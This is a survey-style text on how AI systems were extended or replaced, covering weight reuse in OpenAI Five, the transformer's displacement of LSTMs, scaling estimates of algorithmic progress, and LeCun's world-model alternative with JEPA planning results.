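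Chen and colleagues tested the widening method on ImageNet. They trained a network with only about 30% of the usual number of weights in most layers, then widened it to the standard size. The widened network reached its final accuracy after about 3 million training steps, not counting the steps used to train the smaller network. A network of the same size with random starting weights needed about 5 million steps to match it. Reusing the old weights did no harm in this experiment. They also tried a more flexible method, in which a new network of any design would learn to predict the old network's internal values, but it did not speed up training enough to be worthwhile.

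### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five players, each controlling a character called a hero. A match lasts about 45 minutes, and each team sees only part of the map. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which used five copies of one network to control a whole team. It learned by playing against itself and its earlier versions.

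The developers kept changing the network and its inputs, and the company behind Dota 2 also updated the game. Retraining from scratch after each change would have been too slow and expensive, so the developers adapted the existing weights, a procedure they called surgery. They did this successfully more than twenty times between June 2018 and April 2019, and several other attempts failed.

They gave new units in an ordinary layer random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. The new units therefore had no effect on the next layer until training changed their outgoing weights. New inputs, such as the time until certain creatures appear, also started with weights of zero.

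The largest change came in August 2018, when the developers doubled the network's main layer from 2,048 to 4,096 units and the total number of weights rose from about 44 million to 157 million. This layer was recurrent, meaning that its units feed their outputs back into the layer at the next time step. The developers set the new weights to small random values, as large as they could make them without noticeably weakening the system's play. Weights of zero would have left the new units permanently identical to one another, and weights of normal size would have disturbed the old units.

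Changes to the game had to be handled differently. A player can pay to bring a dead hero back immediately, and a hand-written script controlled this action at first. When the developers gave the network full control of it in one step, the network used it badly, then adapted its whole strategy to games in which both teams misused it. The developers solved this by allowing the new action in a gradually rising share of training games, slowing the increase if the network's skill fell.

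Surgery worked much better for adding things than for removing them. When an input became obsolete, the developers usually had to leave it in place and fix it at a constant value. One abandoned experiment left 128 numbers in the network that no longer did anything useful. A developer later found by accident that setting them all to zero produced a version that won about 55% of its games against the original, though the team never found out why.

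On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0. The developers had switched to a newer version of the game only eight days earlier, which was too little time to train a new network to that level. The match was restricted to 17 of the game's 117 heroes, however, and scripts still chose which items OpenAI Five bought. It later won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, but that figure includes 3,140 games that human teams abandoned, which OpenAI counted as wins.

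### Rerun

In May 2019 the same team trained a new network, Rerun, from random weights. It used the final design, the final version of the game and a simpler training schedule based on what they had learned. Within two months it was winning more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, and it was still improving when they stopped training it.

Rerun needed about 150 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with about 770 for OpenAI Five up to the championship match. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations a second. These figures cover only adjusting the weights, which was roughly 30% of the cost of training, but they suggest that training the finished design from scratch took about a fifth as much computation and produced a much stronger player.

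Starting again from scratch was possible only because the design was finished. The developers had spent ten months finding out which inputs, network size and settings worked, and they often needed a network that already played well, since many features of Dota 2 matter only at a high level. If they had trained a new network for two months after each of twenty changes, the project would have taken forty months. Berner and colleagues call this a naive comparison, because in practice they would have made fewer changes. Keeping the old weights made sense only while the design was still changing.

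The reason OpenAI Five ended up weaker is less clear. Berner and colleagues report that it levelled off below the skill Rerun reached, and leave open how to train a network for so long without this loss. The weights may have still encoded behaviour suited to earlier versions of the game, or the many experiments with training settings may have caused the loss. Rerun avoided both, so comparing the two networks cannot separate these causes. In Net2Net's test, which enlarged the network once and kept the same task, the older weights caused no such loss.

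Adding parts of a game gradually can also help. The team found that a new network could end up weaker if one item, the Divine Rapier, was available from the start of training. A hero who dies drops the Rapier, and an enemy can pick it up, which may have made the rewards too unpredictable to learn from. OpenAI Five had access to the item only after months of training and did not have this problem.

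### Reusing an earlier agent

Surgery works only when the new design is close to the old one. It cannot, for example, turn an ordinary network into a recurrent one, as Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues point out in *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They wanted researchers to routinely reuse earlier agents instead of starting every experiment from scratch, and tested two ways of doing so on ten Atari games.

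The simpler way to extend a system is to keep training the same network. Researchers took DQN, an agent that estimates how much future reward each action will bring, after 200 million frames of training and changed its optimiser, the procedure that sets the size of each correction to the weights. After only 20 million more frames, the agent did as well as one trained with the new optimiser from the start for 400 million frames.

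When the architecture changed, the old agent served as a teacher. The new network first learned from recordings of the teacher's play. It then played for itself, and its training combined the rewards it earned with imitation of the teacher's choices. The weight on imitation gradually fell to zero, because a network that must always stay close to a mediocre teacher cannot become much better than that teacher.

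In one test, the teacher had trained for 400 million frames and the student trained for 10 million, with no help from the teacher after the first 6 million. The student outperformed its teacher in 75% of runs. A student of the same kind trained without a teacher got about 39% of the way from random play to the teacher's level. None of five other ways of using the teacher produced a student that surpassed it within 10 million frames.

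By the same method, Agarwal and colleagues passed DQN's skill to a larger network with a different architecture and a better learning algorithm. After 50 million frames, the new network performed nearly as well as the same network trained for 100 million frames without help. They used the old agent to build its successor but did not extend it, since the new network used none of its weights. The saving is worthwhile only for someone who already has the old agent, which had itself trained for at least 200 million frames.

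## The transformer replaces recurrent networks and spreads, 2017 to 2023

OpenAI Five's largest layer was recurrent, and so were most neural networks for language until 2017. That June, eight researchers at Google published the transformer, a network without recurrence. Within about three years it had replaced recurrent networks in most language research. Developers have since changed many of its parts but kept the overall design, and they have usually trained new weights for each major model.

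### How a recurrent network reads

A recurrent network processes a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state, which it updates by combining it with each new token. The state therefore has to hold everything from earlier tokens that the network will need later.

Simple recurrent networks learned badly from long texts. Backpropagation has to pass each correction back through every step, and the correction usually shrinks on the way, as it does in a network with many layers. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber addressed this in 1997 with long short-term memory, or LSTM, which adds a separate memory. In the standard version, each number c in the memory changes as follows:

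new c = f × old c + i × g

The new information is g, and f and i are "gates" between 0 and 1, which the network calculates from the current token and the previous state. If f stays at 0.99, about 60% of a stored number remains after 50 tokens, compared with about 0.5% if f stays at 0.9. Training can therefore adjust the network to keep f close to 1 for information that will be useful later.

LSTMs were still slow to train. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) explained that each state depends on the one before it, so a computer cannot calculate the state at the fiftieth token until it has calculated the state at the forty-ninth. It can process several texts at once, but long texts take up so much memory that only a few fit. Recurrence therefore kept language researchers from making full use of the graphics processors that had made AlexNet practical.

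Translation researchers had already partly overcome the memory problem. Their systems used one recurrent network, the encoder, to read a sentence and another, the decoder, to write the translation. A mechanism called attention gave the decoder access to the encoder's state at every word, not just the last. In *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015), adding one form of attention raised an English–German system's score by 2.8 points on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how closely a translation's wording matches a human translation. Vaswani and colleagues later built a system that used attention without recurrent networks.

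### Attention step by step

In a transformer, each token starts as a list of numbers. The network multiplies this list by three tables of learned weights to get a query, a key and a value. It compares queries with keys to decide how much each token should contribute, and the values are what the tokens contribute. The whole calculation is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the length of each query and key. Take the two-token text "river bank", with invented numbers and d = 4:

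| Token | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| river | (0, 1, 2, 2) | (2, 0, 1, 1) | (10, 0) |
| bank | (1, 1, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0, 1) | (0, 10) |

The network calculates a new list of numbers for "bank" like this:

1. It multiplies the query for "bank" by each key, number by number, and adds up the results. This gives a score of 4 for "river" and 2 for "bank" itself.
2. It divides both scores by √4, which gives 2 and 1.
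3. The softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The share for "river" is e² ÷ (e² + e¹) = 0.73, which leaves 0.27 for "bank".
4. It averages the values using these shares: 0.73 × (10, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 10) = (7.3, 2.7).

The result for "bank" contains a good deal of information from "river", which later layers can use to distinguish a riverbank from a financial bank. For "river", both scores are 4, so the shares are equal and the result is (5, 5).

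A model that learns to predict the next token must not have access to "bank" when it predicts what follows "river", because "bank" is the answer. When computing the result for "river", the network therefore sets the score for "bank" to minus infinity, which makes its share zero and the result (10, 0). This mask lets training test the model's predictions at every position in a text at the same time.

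Dividing the scores by √d keeps them from growing with the length of the queries. If the numbers in the queries and keys vary independently with a variance of 1, typical scores before the division are around √d, or 8 when d is 64. A difference of 8 between two scores would give one token more than 99.9% of the two tokens' combined share, and backpropagation could then hardly adjust the weights.

Vaswani and colleagues ran eight of these calculations in parallel in each layer, with separate weights, so that a token could draw on several others in different ways. After attention, a small ordinary network processed each token separately. Attention ignores word order, so they added a pattern of sines and cosines to each token to mark its position.

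For n tokens, each represented by m numbers, the computation in an attention layer grows as n²m, while a recurrent layer's grows as nm². If m is 512, attention needs about a tenth of the recurrent layer's computation for 50 tokens, but about ten times as much for 5,000. However, attention can do nearly all of its computation in parallel, and it connects any two tokens in a single step.

### The translation results

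One recurrent competitor was GNMT, Google's own translation system. According to *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), its encoder and decoder each had eight LSTM layers. The table compares it with other systems on two standard tests. The last two columns give estimated training computation in units of 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations.

| System | BLEU, English–German | BLEU, English–French | Computation, German | Computation, French |
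|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 39.9 | 23 | 140 |
| Recurrent network with "mixture of experts" layers | 26.0 | 40.6 | 20 | 120 |
| ConvS2S, a convolutional network | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 | 150 |
| Several GNMT networks combined | 26.3 | 41.2 | 180 | 1,100 |
| Transformer, base size | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Transformer, large size | 28.4 | 41.8 | 23 | 23 |

The large transformer beat a single GNMT network on German by 3.8 points using the same amount of computation, and the base version beat it by 2.7 points using a seventh as much. The French result is less clear. The base transformer had the lowest score in the paper's table, although it also used far less computation than the other systems. The large transformer scored 41.8 in the table but 41.0 in the paper's discussion of the results. At 41.0, it would rank just behind the combined GNMT networks and ahead of every single network.

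The benefit of parallel training became clearer a year later. Vaswani and colleagues had trained their large model for three and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors. *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reports training a large transformer in 85 minutes on 16 machines. That model scored 29.3 on the German test.

Vaswani and colleagues discarded recurrence and trained new weights but kept much else from the earlier systems. The transformer still had an encoder and a decoder connected by attention, divided words into smaller tokens and produced its translation one token at a time. It also used the same training data and tests. The transformer replaced the earlier architecture, but this was a much smaller change than the one from hand-designed features to AlexNet. Some recent models combine attention with new kinds of recurrent layer.

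### From GPT to GPT-4

In 2018 OpenAI published GPT, a transformer trained to predict the next token in books and then adapted to particular language tasks. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) describes the GPT design as the decoder of the 2017 transformer without the part that receives information from the encoder. OpenAI then built two larger versions of GPT.

| Model | Weights | Training text | Main change to the design |
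|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (2018) | 117 million | About 7,000 books | Only the decoder remained |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.5 billion | 8 million web pages | Normalisation moved to before each part of a layer |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens from the web, books and Wikipedia | Every second layer limited attention to nearby tokens |

OpenAI announced GPT-2 as a "direct scale-up" of the first GPT, a description that tf-transformers' *OpenAI GPT2* repeats. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that GPT-3 used GPT-2's architecture except for its limits on attention. OpenAI trained eight sizes of that design, the smallest with 125 million weights, to measure the effect of size.

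GPT-3 could often do a task when given a few examples in its input, with no change to its weights. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that this ability grew fastest as the models got larger. This ability made GPT-3 broad in a way that no recurrent language model had been, but the model retained nothing from the examples once they were no longer in its input.

OpenAI trained new weights for each of GPT, GPT-2 and GPT-3, so it was extending an architecture rather than a trained system. In 2022 it did extend a trained system, making InstructGPT by training GPT-3 further on examples and ratings from people. The catalogue *Transformer models* (2023) describes the GPT-3.5 models behind the first ChatGPT as basically versions of InstructGPT. OpenAI described GPT-4 (2023) as a transformer but did not publish its size or design details, so outsiders cannot check how much it kept from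 earlier models.

Later models may have relied more on weights from earlier models. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, all trained to reason at length, on the same base model, GPT-4o. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

Much smaller models have since outperformed GPT-3. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, has 20.9 billion weights and uses only 3.6 billion of them for each token, according to *LLMs4All* (2025). Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the model took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 and scores substantially higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects.

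### Images, games and robots

The transformer soon spread beyond language. In 2020, researchers at Google introduced the vision transformer, which cuts a picture into small squares and treats each square as a token. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into squares of 16 by 16, becomes 196 tokens. Trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, the vision transformer scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. Trained on up to 300 million pictures, it outperformed them, and its accuracy on ImageNet rose to 88.6%. A larger version passed 90% the following year.

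The vision transformer lacked convolution's built-in assumption about images, so it had to learn more from data. This was a handicap when the training dataset was small, but not when it was very large. Sutton had described the same pattern in "The Bitter Lesson" a year earlier.

DeepMind trained Gato, a single network, on 604 tasks. *A Generalist Agent* (2022) describes how its developers turned text, images, button presses and robot arm movements into tokens, joined them into sequences and trained a transformer to predict the next token. The same weights could then play Atari games, describe pictures, hold a conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

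Gato learned games and robot control by imitating recordings, mostly of specialised agents, and reached at least half of the expert score on about 450 of its tasks. MuZero, which had trained on each Atari game separately, was much stronger at those games. Goertzel and Wigmore expected roughly this gap for an unfinished general system, but a simpler explanation is that Gato had only 1.2 billion weights and learned mainly by imitation. Gato's breadth also came almost entirely from tasks it had trained on, so it is weak evidence of generality by Chollet's standard.

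Researchers have continued to build agents of this kind. *OmniActor* (2025) lists several that handle both computer screens and robots, including Magma and GEA. Unlike Gato, which was trained from scratch, these two extend models already trained on language and images.

### "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", based on tests of an early version of GPT-4 before its release. They argued that people could reasonably view it as an early and incomplete AGI because it did well in fields as varied as mathematics, programming, medicine and law, often on problems they had invented to avoid any it might have memorised. For instance, they asked it how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and its answer was to lay out the eggs in three rows of three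 on top of the book.

The paper also reported that GPT-4 did not learn from experience and planned poorly because it could not go back and revise the tokens it had produced. It often got short sums wrong when it had to answer at once, but rarely when it wrote out the steps. Although Bubeck and colleagues were enthusiastic about GPT-4, they thought a more complete AGI might need something beyond next-word prediction, and they did not claim that enlarging GPT-4 would be enough.

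Critics objected mainly to the evidence. Marcus pointed out that OpenAI had not released that version or disclosed its training data, so outsiders could not repeat the tests or check whether the training data contained similar problems. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, accused large companies of using the research paper format for publicity. Bubeck and colleagues had themselves called their approach subjective and informal. Inventing new problems was a sensible precaution, but striking examples cannot show how often a model fails.

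The claim in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" that GPT-4 was unusually broad has held up better than the paper's title. On the scale Hendrycks and colleagues proposed, GPT-4 was only about a quarter of the way to AGI, and GPT-5 has since more than doubled its score. Most of GPT-4's difficulty with short sums disappeared in models trained to reason before answering.

### What has changed inside the transformer

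Developers have modified or replaced nearly every part of the 2017 design. The table lists the main changes in language models.

| Part | In 2017 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Marking of positions | Sines and cosines added to each token | Learned numbers in GPT-2; now often "rotary" encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position |
| Normalisation, which keeps numbers in a workable range | After each part of a layer | Before it, in GPT-2 and most later models; often a simpler formula, RMSNorm |
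| Attention | Separate keys and values for each of the eight calculations | Limited to nearby tokens in some layers; shared keys and values in Llama 3; compressed ones in DeepSeek's models |
| The small network that processes each token | One in each layer | In many models a "mixture of experts", with many such networks and a selector that uses only a few per token |

A mixture of experts lets a model have many more weights without a matching rise in computation per token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion weights but uses 5.1 billion, or about 4%, for each token. Researchers used the technique in LSTM networks before the transformer was introduced, including the one in the translation table, so it is another part carried over from recurrent systems.

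Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later, and finds that their algorithms do not look very different. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that between 2022 and 2024 developers mainly made models bigger and trained them on more data. Since then, he says, they have made larger changes to the architecture, such as DeepSeek's compressed attention.

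### How much the architecture mattered

Newer language models also had more weights, more data and more computation, so their higher scores do not show how much the transformer contributed. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, tried to separate these causes using 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a formula that researchers at DeepMind had fitted to transformers:

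loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, N is the number of weights in the model, D is the number of tokens it trained on, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues treated better methods as equivalent to increases in N and D. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given loss had halved about every 8 months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months.

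By this method, the transformer lowered the loss as much as a 7.2-fold increase in computation would have, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. The 95% range is 3.3 to 45.7, so the estimate is very rough. It also assumes that the transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every size. Ho and colleagues also tried formulas in which the benefit of size changed over time, and these fitted the data almost as well.

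Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption directly. They trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text, with between about 1.6 million and 29 million weights. They also trained a "retro" transformer with the older kinds of position marking, normalisation and other parts. For each design, they fitted the formula

loss − 1.9 = k/Cᵖ

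where C is the training computation, k is a constant and 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can avoid. The exponent p determines how quickly a design improves with more computation. It was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one.

These small differences compound as computation grows. Using ten times as much computation reduces the LSTM's avoidable loss by a factor of 10^0.067, or about 14%. The modern transformer needs only 10^(0.067/0.093), or 5.3, times as much for the same reduction. Its advantage therefore almost doubles each time the LSTM's computation increases tenfold. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

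Gundlach and colleagues extended these lines to much larger models and estimated a 77-fold advantage at the amounts of computation typical of 2017. By 2023, all the improvements they counted since the LSTM amounted to a 3,360-fold gain. The switch to the transformer accounted for a factor of 352, or 72% of the gain measured in doublings. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data accounted for another factor of 3.7.

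They compare their result for 2017 with a 60-fold gain that they attribute to Ho and colleagues, who were only quoting a figure of about 60 from an earlier study of translation systems. Ho and colleagues' own estimate was the 7.2 given above, so the two studies' results differ more than this comparison suggests.

The larger figures rely on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI criticised an earlier version of the analysis for extending its lines across five orders of magnitude. In the revised version, changing the gap between the exponents by a quarter moves the 2023 total from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because its training passed corrections back over only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformers trained on sequences of 128. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that few people have studied how best to scale up LSTMs.

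They measured the difference between the exponents but did not establish its cause. One likely cause is that an LSTM's memory has a fixed size however long the text is, while a transformer can draw on every earlier token. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2020 that LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a text about as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. Larger models benefit more from distant context, so this limit should matter more as models grow.

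Changes to the transformer since 2017 seem much less important in small tests. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han trained combinations of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data raised efficiency 12-fold, while better designs and training settings raised it 3.7-fold. They add that many design changes were meant to make very large training runs possible, a benefit that small experiments cannot measure. The mixture of experts may also matter more than small tests suggest. Gundlach and colleagues counted it as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found its advantage grew with scale and estimated it at 7-fold and 20-fold.

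### Judging a new design while it is small

If a design's advantage grows with scale, small experiments will underestimate it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a summary of related work, argued that the largest advances needed a great deal of computation to develop and validate. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the transformer was a huge improvement even at very small scale.

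The measurements by Gundlach and colleagues partly support the objection. A small test on text would have favoured the transformer but given little indication of how large its lead would become. In other cases, a small test would have favoured the wrong design. The vision transformer performed worse than convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet alone, and Ho and colleagues cite work in which LSTMs were more efficient than small transformers.

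People who want to replace the transformer can therefore reasonably ask for patience when a small version of their design does poorly. Goertzel and Wigmore made a similar request for unfinished AGI systems, but developers of a neural network can partly test whether patience is warranted. They can train the network at several sizes and check whether it improves faster with size than the transformer does, even if it starts out behind. Faster improvement would justify a larger experiment, though the trend may change at sizes nobody has tried. It would be evidence only of how efficiently the design learns to predict its training data, and a network can predict text very well without being able to store a new memory.

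## Language models or world models, 2022 to 2026

Yann LeCun, who trained some of the first convolutional networks, thinks predicting text is the wrong basis for a general system, however efficiently a network does it. He wants to replace language models with systems built around a world model, which learns to predict how an action will change a situation. MuZero had planned with such a model, but only for one game at a time. Other researchers have tried to make language models work in the physical world by training them further on pictures and robot movements. In October 2026 a small experiment compared the two kinds of system on the same robot.

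### LeCun's case against language models

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) starts from how fast people learn. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while AI systems need enormous numbers of trials and are still less reliable. LeCun attributes the difference to the model people already have of how the world works, which they acquired mostly by watching it. A learner with that model can tell that taking a bend too fast is a mistake without having to skid off the road.

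LeCun gives two reasons why larger language models would not be enough. First, they work with tokens. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is finite, but no one could list every possible next frame of a video. Second, a language model does not search for a good course of action by comparing what different actions would lead to. In *World Models*, the slides for an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, he contrasts systems that go straight from a situation to an action with systems that plan, and puts agents based on language models in the first group (LeCun, 2026).

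The slides also compare a language model's training data with what a four-year-old has seen. A language model typically trains on about 30 trillion tokens, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that two million optic nerve fibres each carry one byte a second, for a total of 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes. He repeated the comparison in Paris in July, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026).

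This comparison counts bytes, which overstate the information in vision because one moment is usually almost the same as the next. V-JEPA 2, a video model that LeCun's former colleagues at Meta trained, learned from a million hours of video, about sixty times the child's waking hours, yet it is far less capable than a four-year-old. The child must therefore have some advantage other than the amount of visual data, such as being able to act on the world or learning more from each hour. LeCun's point about driving is stronger and does not depend on the byte count.

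LeCun's 2022 design has six modules. Perception estimates the current state of the world. An actor proposes actions, the world model predicts their results, and a cost module rates how undesirable those results are. A short-term memory keeps track of states and costs, and a "configurator" adjusts the other modules for the task. LeCun called the configurator the most mysterious part because he had no method for it to find subgoals. He also left open whether anyone could train a world model with several levels of abstraction from video.

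### The error argument

LeCun's best-known argument against language models is a short calculation, which he has presented in talks since 2023. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, and that the errors are independent. A text of n tokens is then correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of introducing an error, a text of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and a text of 5,000 tokens has less than a 1% chance. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes a slide describing the problem as unfixable "without a major redesign".

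Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions its two assumptions, that errors are independent and that a model cannot recover from them. Even if both assumptions hold, the formula does not set a fixed limit on length. A text has an even chance of being correct at a length of about 0.69/e tokens, where e is the error rate per token. This length is about 693 tokens for an error rate of 0.001 and 6,930 for a rate of 0.0001. Cutting the error rate tenfold allows texts ten times as long, so length is capped only if the error rate stops falling.

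At the same average error rate, errors that come in clusters affect fewer texts than independent ones. Suppose a model averages one error per 1,000 tokens, but its errors always come in runs of ten. It then produces one run per 10,000 tokens, so about 90% of 1,000-token texts contain no errors.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes that most of the risk lies in a small number of key tokens, such as the choice of method in a proof. With k key tokens, the probability of a correct text becomes

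(1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_key and e_non are the error rates for key tokens and for the rest. With 20 key tokens in 1,000, a 1% error rate for those and a 0.001% rate for the others, the text is correct about 81% of the time. However, LeCun's formula gives the same figure if e is the average of the two rates. The distinction matters only if longer texts contain proportionally fewer key tokens. If a text of 2,000 tokens has 40 of them, the probability falls to 66%, but if it has only 25, the probability is 76%.

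Errors would accumulate faster if early ones made later ones more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this happening when errors stay in the context. In its simple model, the error rate at step t is q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹, where q is the rate without earlier mistakes and c is the strength of the effect. If q is 0.1% and c is 0.005, the rate reaches about 1.2% by step 500. The paper did not estimate q or c from data, so the formula illustrates the possible effect but doesn't show how large it is in practice.

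The ability to correct errors changes the calculation most. If the 1,000-token text, with e at 0.001, is divided into ten equal sections, each section has a 90.5% chance of being correct. If a checker finds every faulty section and the model rewrites each one once, the chance that a section is still wrong falls from 9.5% to 0.9%. The whole text is then correct 91% of the time instead of 37%, and the model writes about a tenth more text. If the checker misses half of the faulty sections, the whole text is correct 59% of the time. The benefit therefore depends heavily on whether the task allows reliable checking. Tests can catch many mistakes in a program, but few comparable tests exist for a business plan.

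In most reasoning, a model can also correct itself by writing that the last step was wrong and continuing from there. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) states the error argument formally, but for a problem with a single correct response, where one wrong token makes the whole response wrong. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* raised a related objection, that text can be unlike a model's training data and still be true.

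The argument applies to world models too. LeCun's planner feeds the world model's predictions back into it step by step, and small errors accumulate. A robot can limit the errors by planning fewer steps ahead and looking again after each action. Similar remedies are available to language models.

### How long the tasks have become

Measurements of how models perform on long tasks indirectly test the error argument. METR, which evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The table gives its estimates for five models.

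| Model | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | At least 16 hours |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days for the full series since 2019. The first three figures in the table come from that release. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, so the last row is not reliable evidence of a trend.

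These horizons are measured in hours of human work, not tokens, and a model that finishes half of its tasks is still unreliable. If the failure rate were constant for each minute of human work, a model with a 214-minute horizon would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to 69 minutes. The models METR tests can also run code and read the results, so some of the correction comes from their harness, and software is easier to check than most work.

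The figures are evidence against a fixed ceiling. If each model has a constant failure rate per minute, the increase from 3.5 to 214 minutes means that the rate fell by a factor of about 61 in less than two and a half years. Developers kept next-token generation, the part LeCun blamed, although he could reply that the reinforcement learning behind recent models amounts to the redesign he called for. In the slides for his 2026 lecture, LeCun omits the formula and relies on his arguments about data, planning and the physical world. METR's software tasks have little bearing on those arguments.

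### Predicting an encoding

The central part of LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A video generator must predict every pixel, including the movement of each leaf on a tree. A JEPA turns the video into a shorter list of numbers, called an encoding, and predicts only the next encoding, which can omit details such as the leaves' movement.

Suppose that a robot has to move a cup to the place shown in a photograph, and that each encoding has just two numbers:

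1. An encoder turns the current camera picture into (0, 0) and the goal picture into (3, 1).
2. The planner proposes two series of movements. The world model predicts that one will lead to (2, 1) and the other to (1, −1).
3. The planner measures the squared distance from each prediction to the goal, which is 1 for the first series and 8 for the other, and picks the first.
4. The robot makes the first movement, takes another picture and plans again.

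Real encodings have hundreds of numbers or more, and the planner evaluates many sequences of movements. It can also use backpropagation to calculate how to change a movement to bring the predicted result closer to the goal.

Training can collapse, meaning that the encoder gives every picture the same encoding. The predictor is then always right, but the network has learned nothing. One remedy, SIGReg, penalizes the network unless its encodings follow a bell curve in every direction. V-JEPA 2 avoids collapse by predicting the encodings produced by a slowly updated copy of its encoder.

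LeCun recommends abandoning generative models, but the JEPA systems described here still use transformers. They differ from language models mainly in what they are trained to predict and how they choose actions. LeCun wants to discard the weights, the training objective and most of the surrounding system, while his colleagues have so far kept much of the architecture.

### V-JEPA 2 and H-JEPA

Researchers at Meta published V-JEPA 2 in June 2025, while LeCun was still the company's chief AI scientist. They trained its encoder on unlabelled video, then froze it and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm video paired with data on the arm's movements. The resulting system, V-JEPA 2-AC, controlled arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a controller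 trained to imitate demonstrations, succeeded in 15% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box.

However, people had to give V-JEPA 2-AC pictures of intermediate goals, such as the cup in the gripper. Planning was also slow. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, reports that V-JEPA 2-AC took about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about four minutes for planning by generating video.

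In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) removed the need for intermediate pictures in one task. Their system, HWM, used one world model to plan long steps and another to plan short ones, and the long-range planner supplied subgoals to the short-range planner. Given only a picture of the final result, a real robot arm using HWM picked up and placed an object in 70% of trials, compared with none when it used a single level of planning.

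HWM's two levels shared one kind of encoding, but *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, October 2026) trained a separate encoding for each level. In most of the experiments, a step at each level covered twice as much time as a step at the level below. Longer steps favor encodings that omit details that change too fast to predict. In a test where a simulated four-legged "ant" had to find its way through a maze, the higher levels' encodings lost its leg positions but kept its location.

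In the maze, a single-level model reached the goal in 18% of trials, a two-level model in 39% and a three-level model in 73%. A fourth level reduced success to 63%. The three-level model also needed less computation for planning than the single-level one. When the researchers used its higher encodings only to measure the distance to the goal, and did all the planning at the lowest level, success was at most 22%, so most of the improvement depended on planning with subgoals.

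In other tests the hierarchy helped less. In Push-T, a task of pushing a T-shaped block into position, two levels worked well but three did badly. The recordings were short, and the three-level model could train on only 58% of the moves available to the single-level one. In the two simulated object-handling tasks, slow and fast changes were too close in speed for the higher levels to discard much detail.

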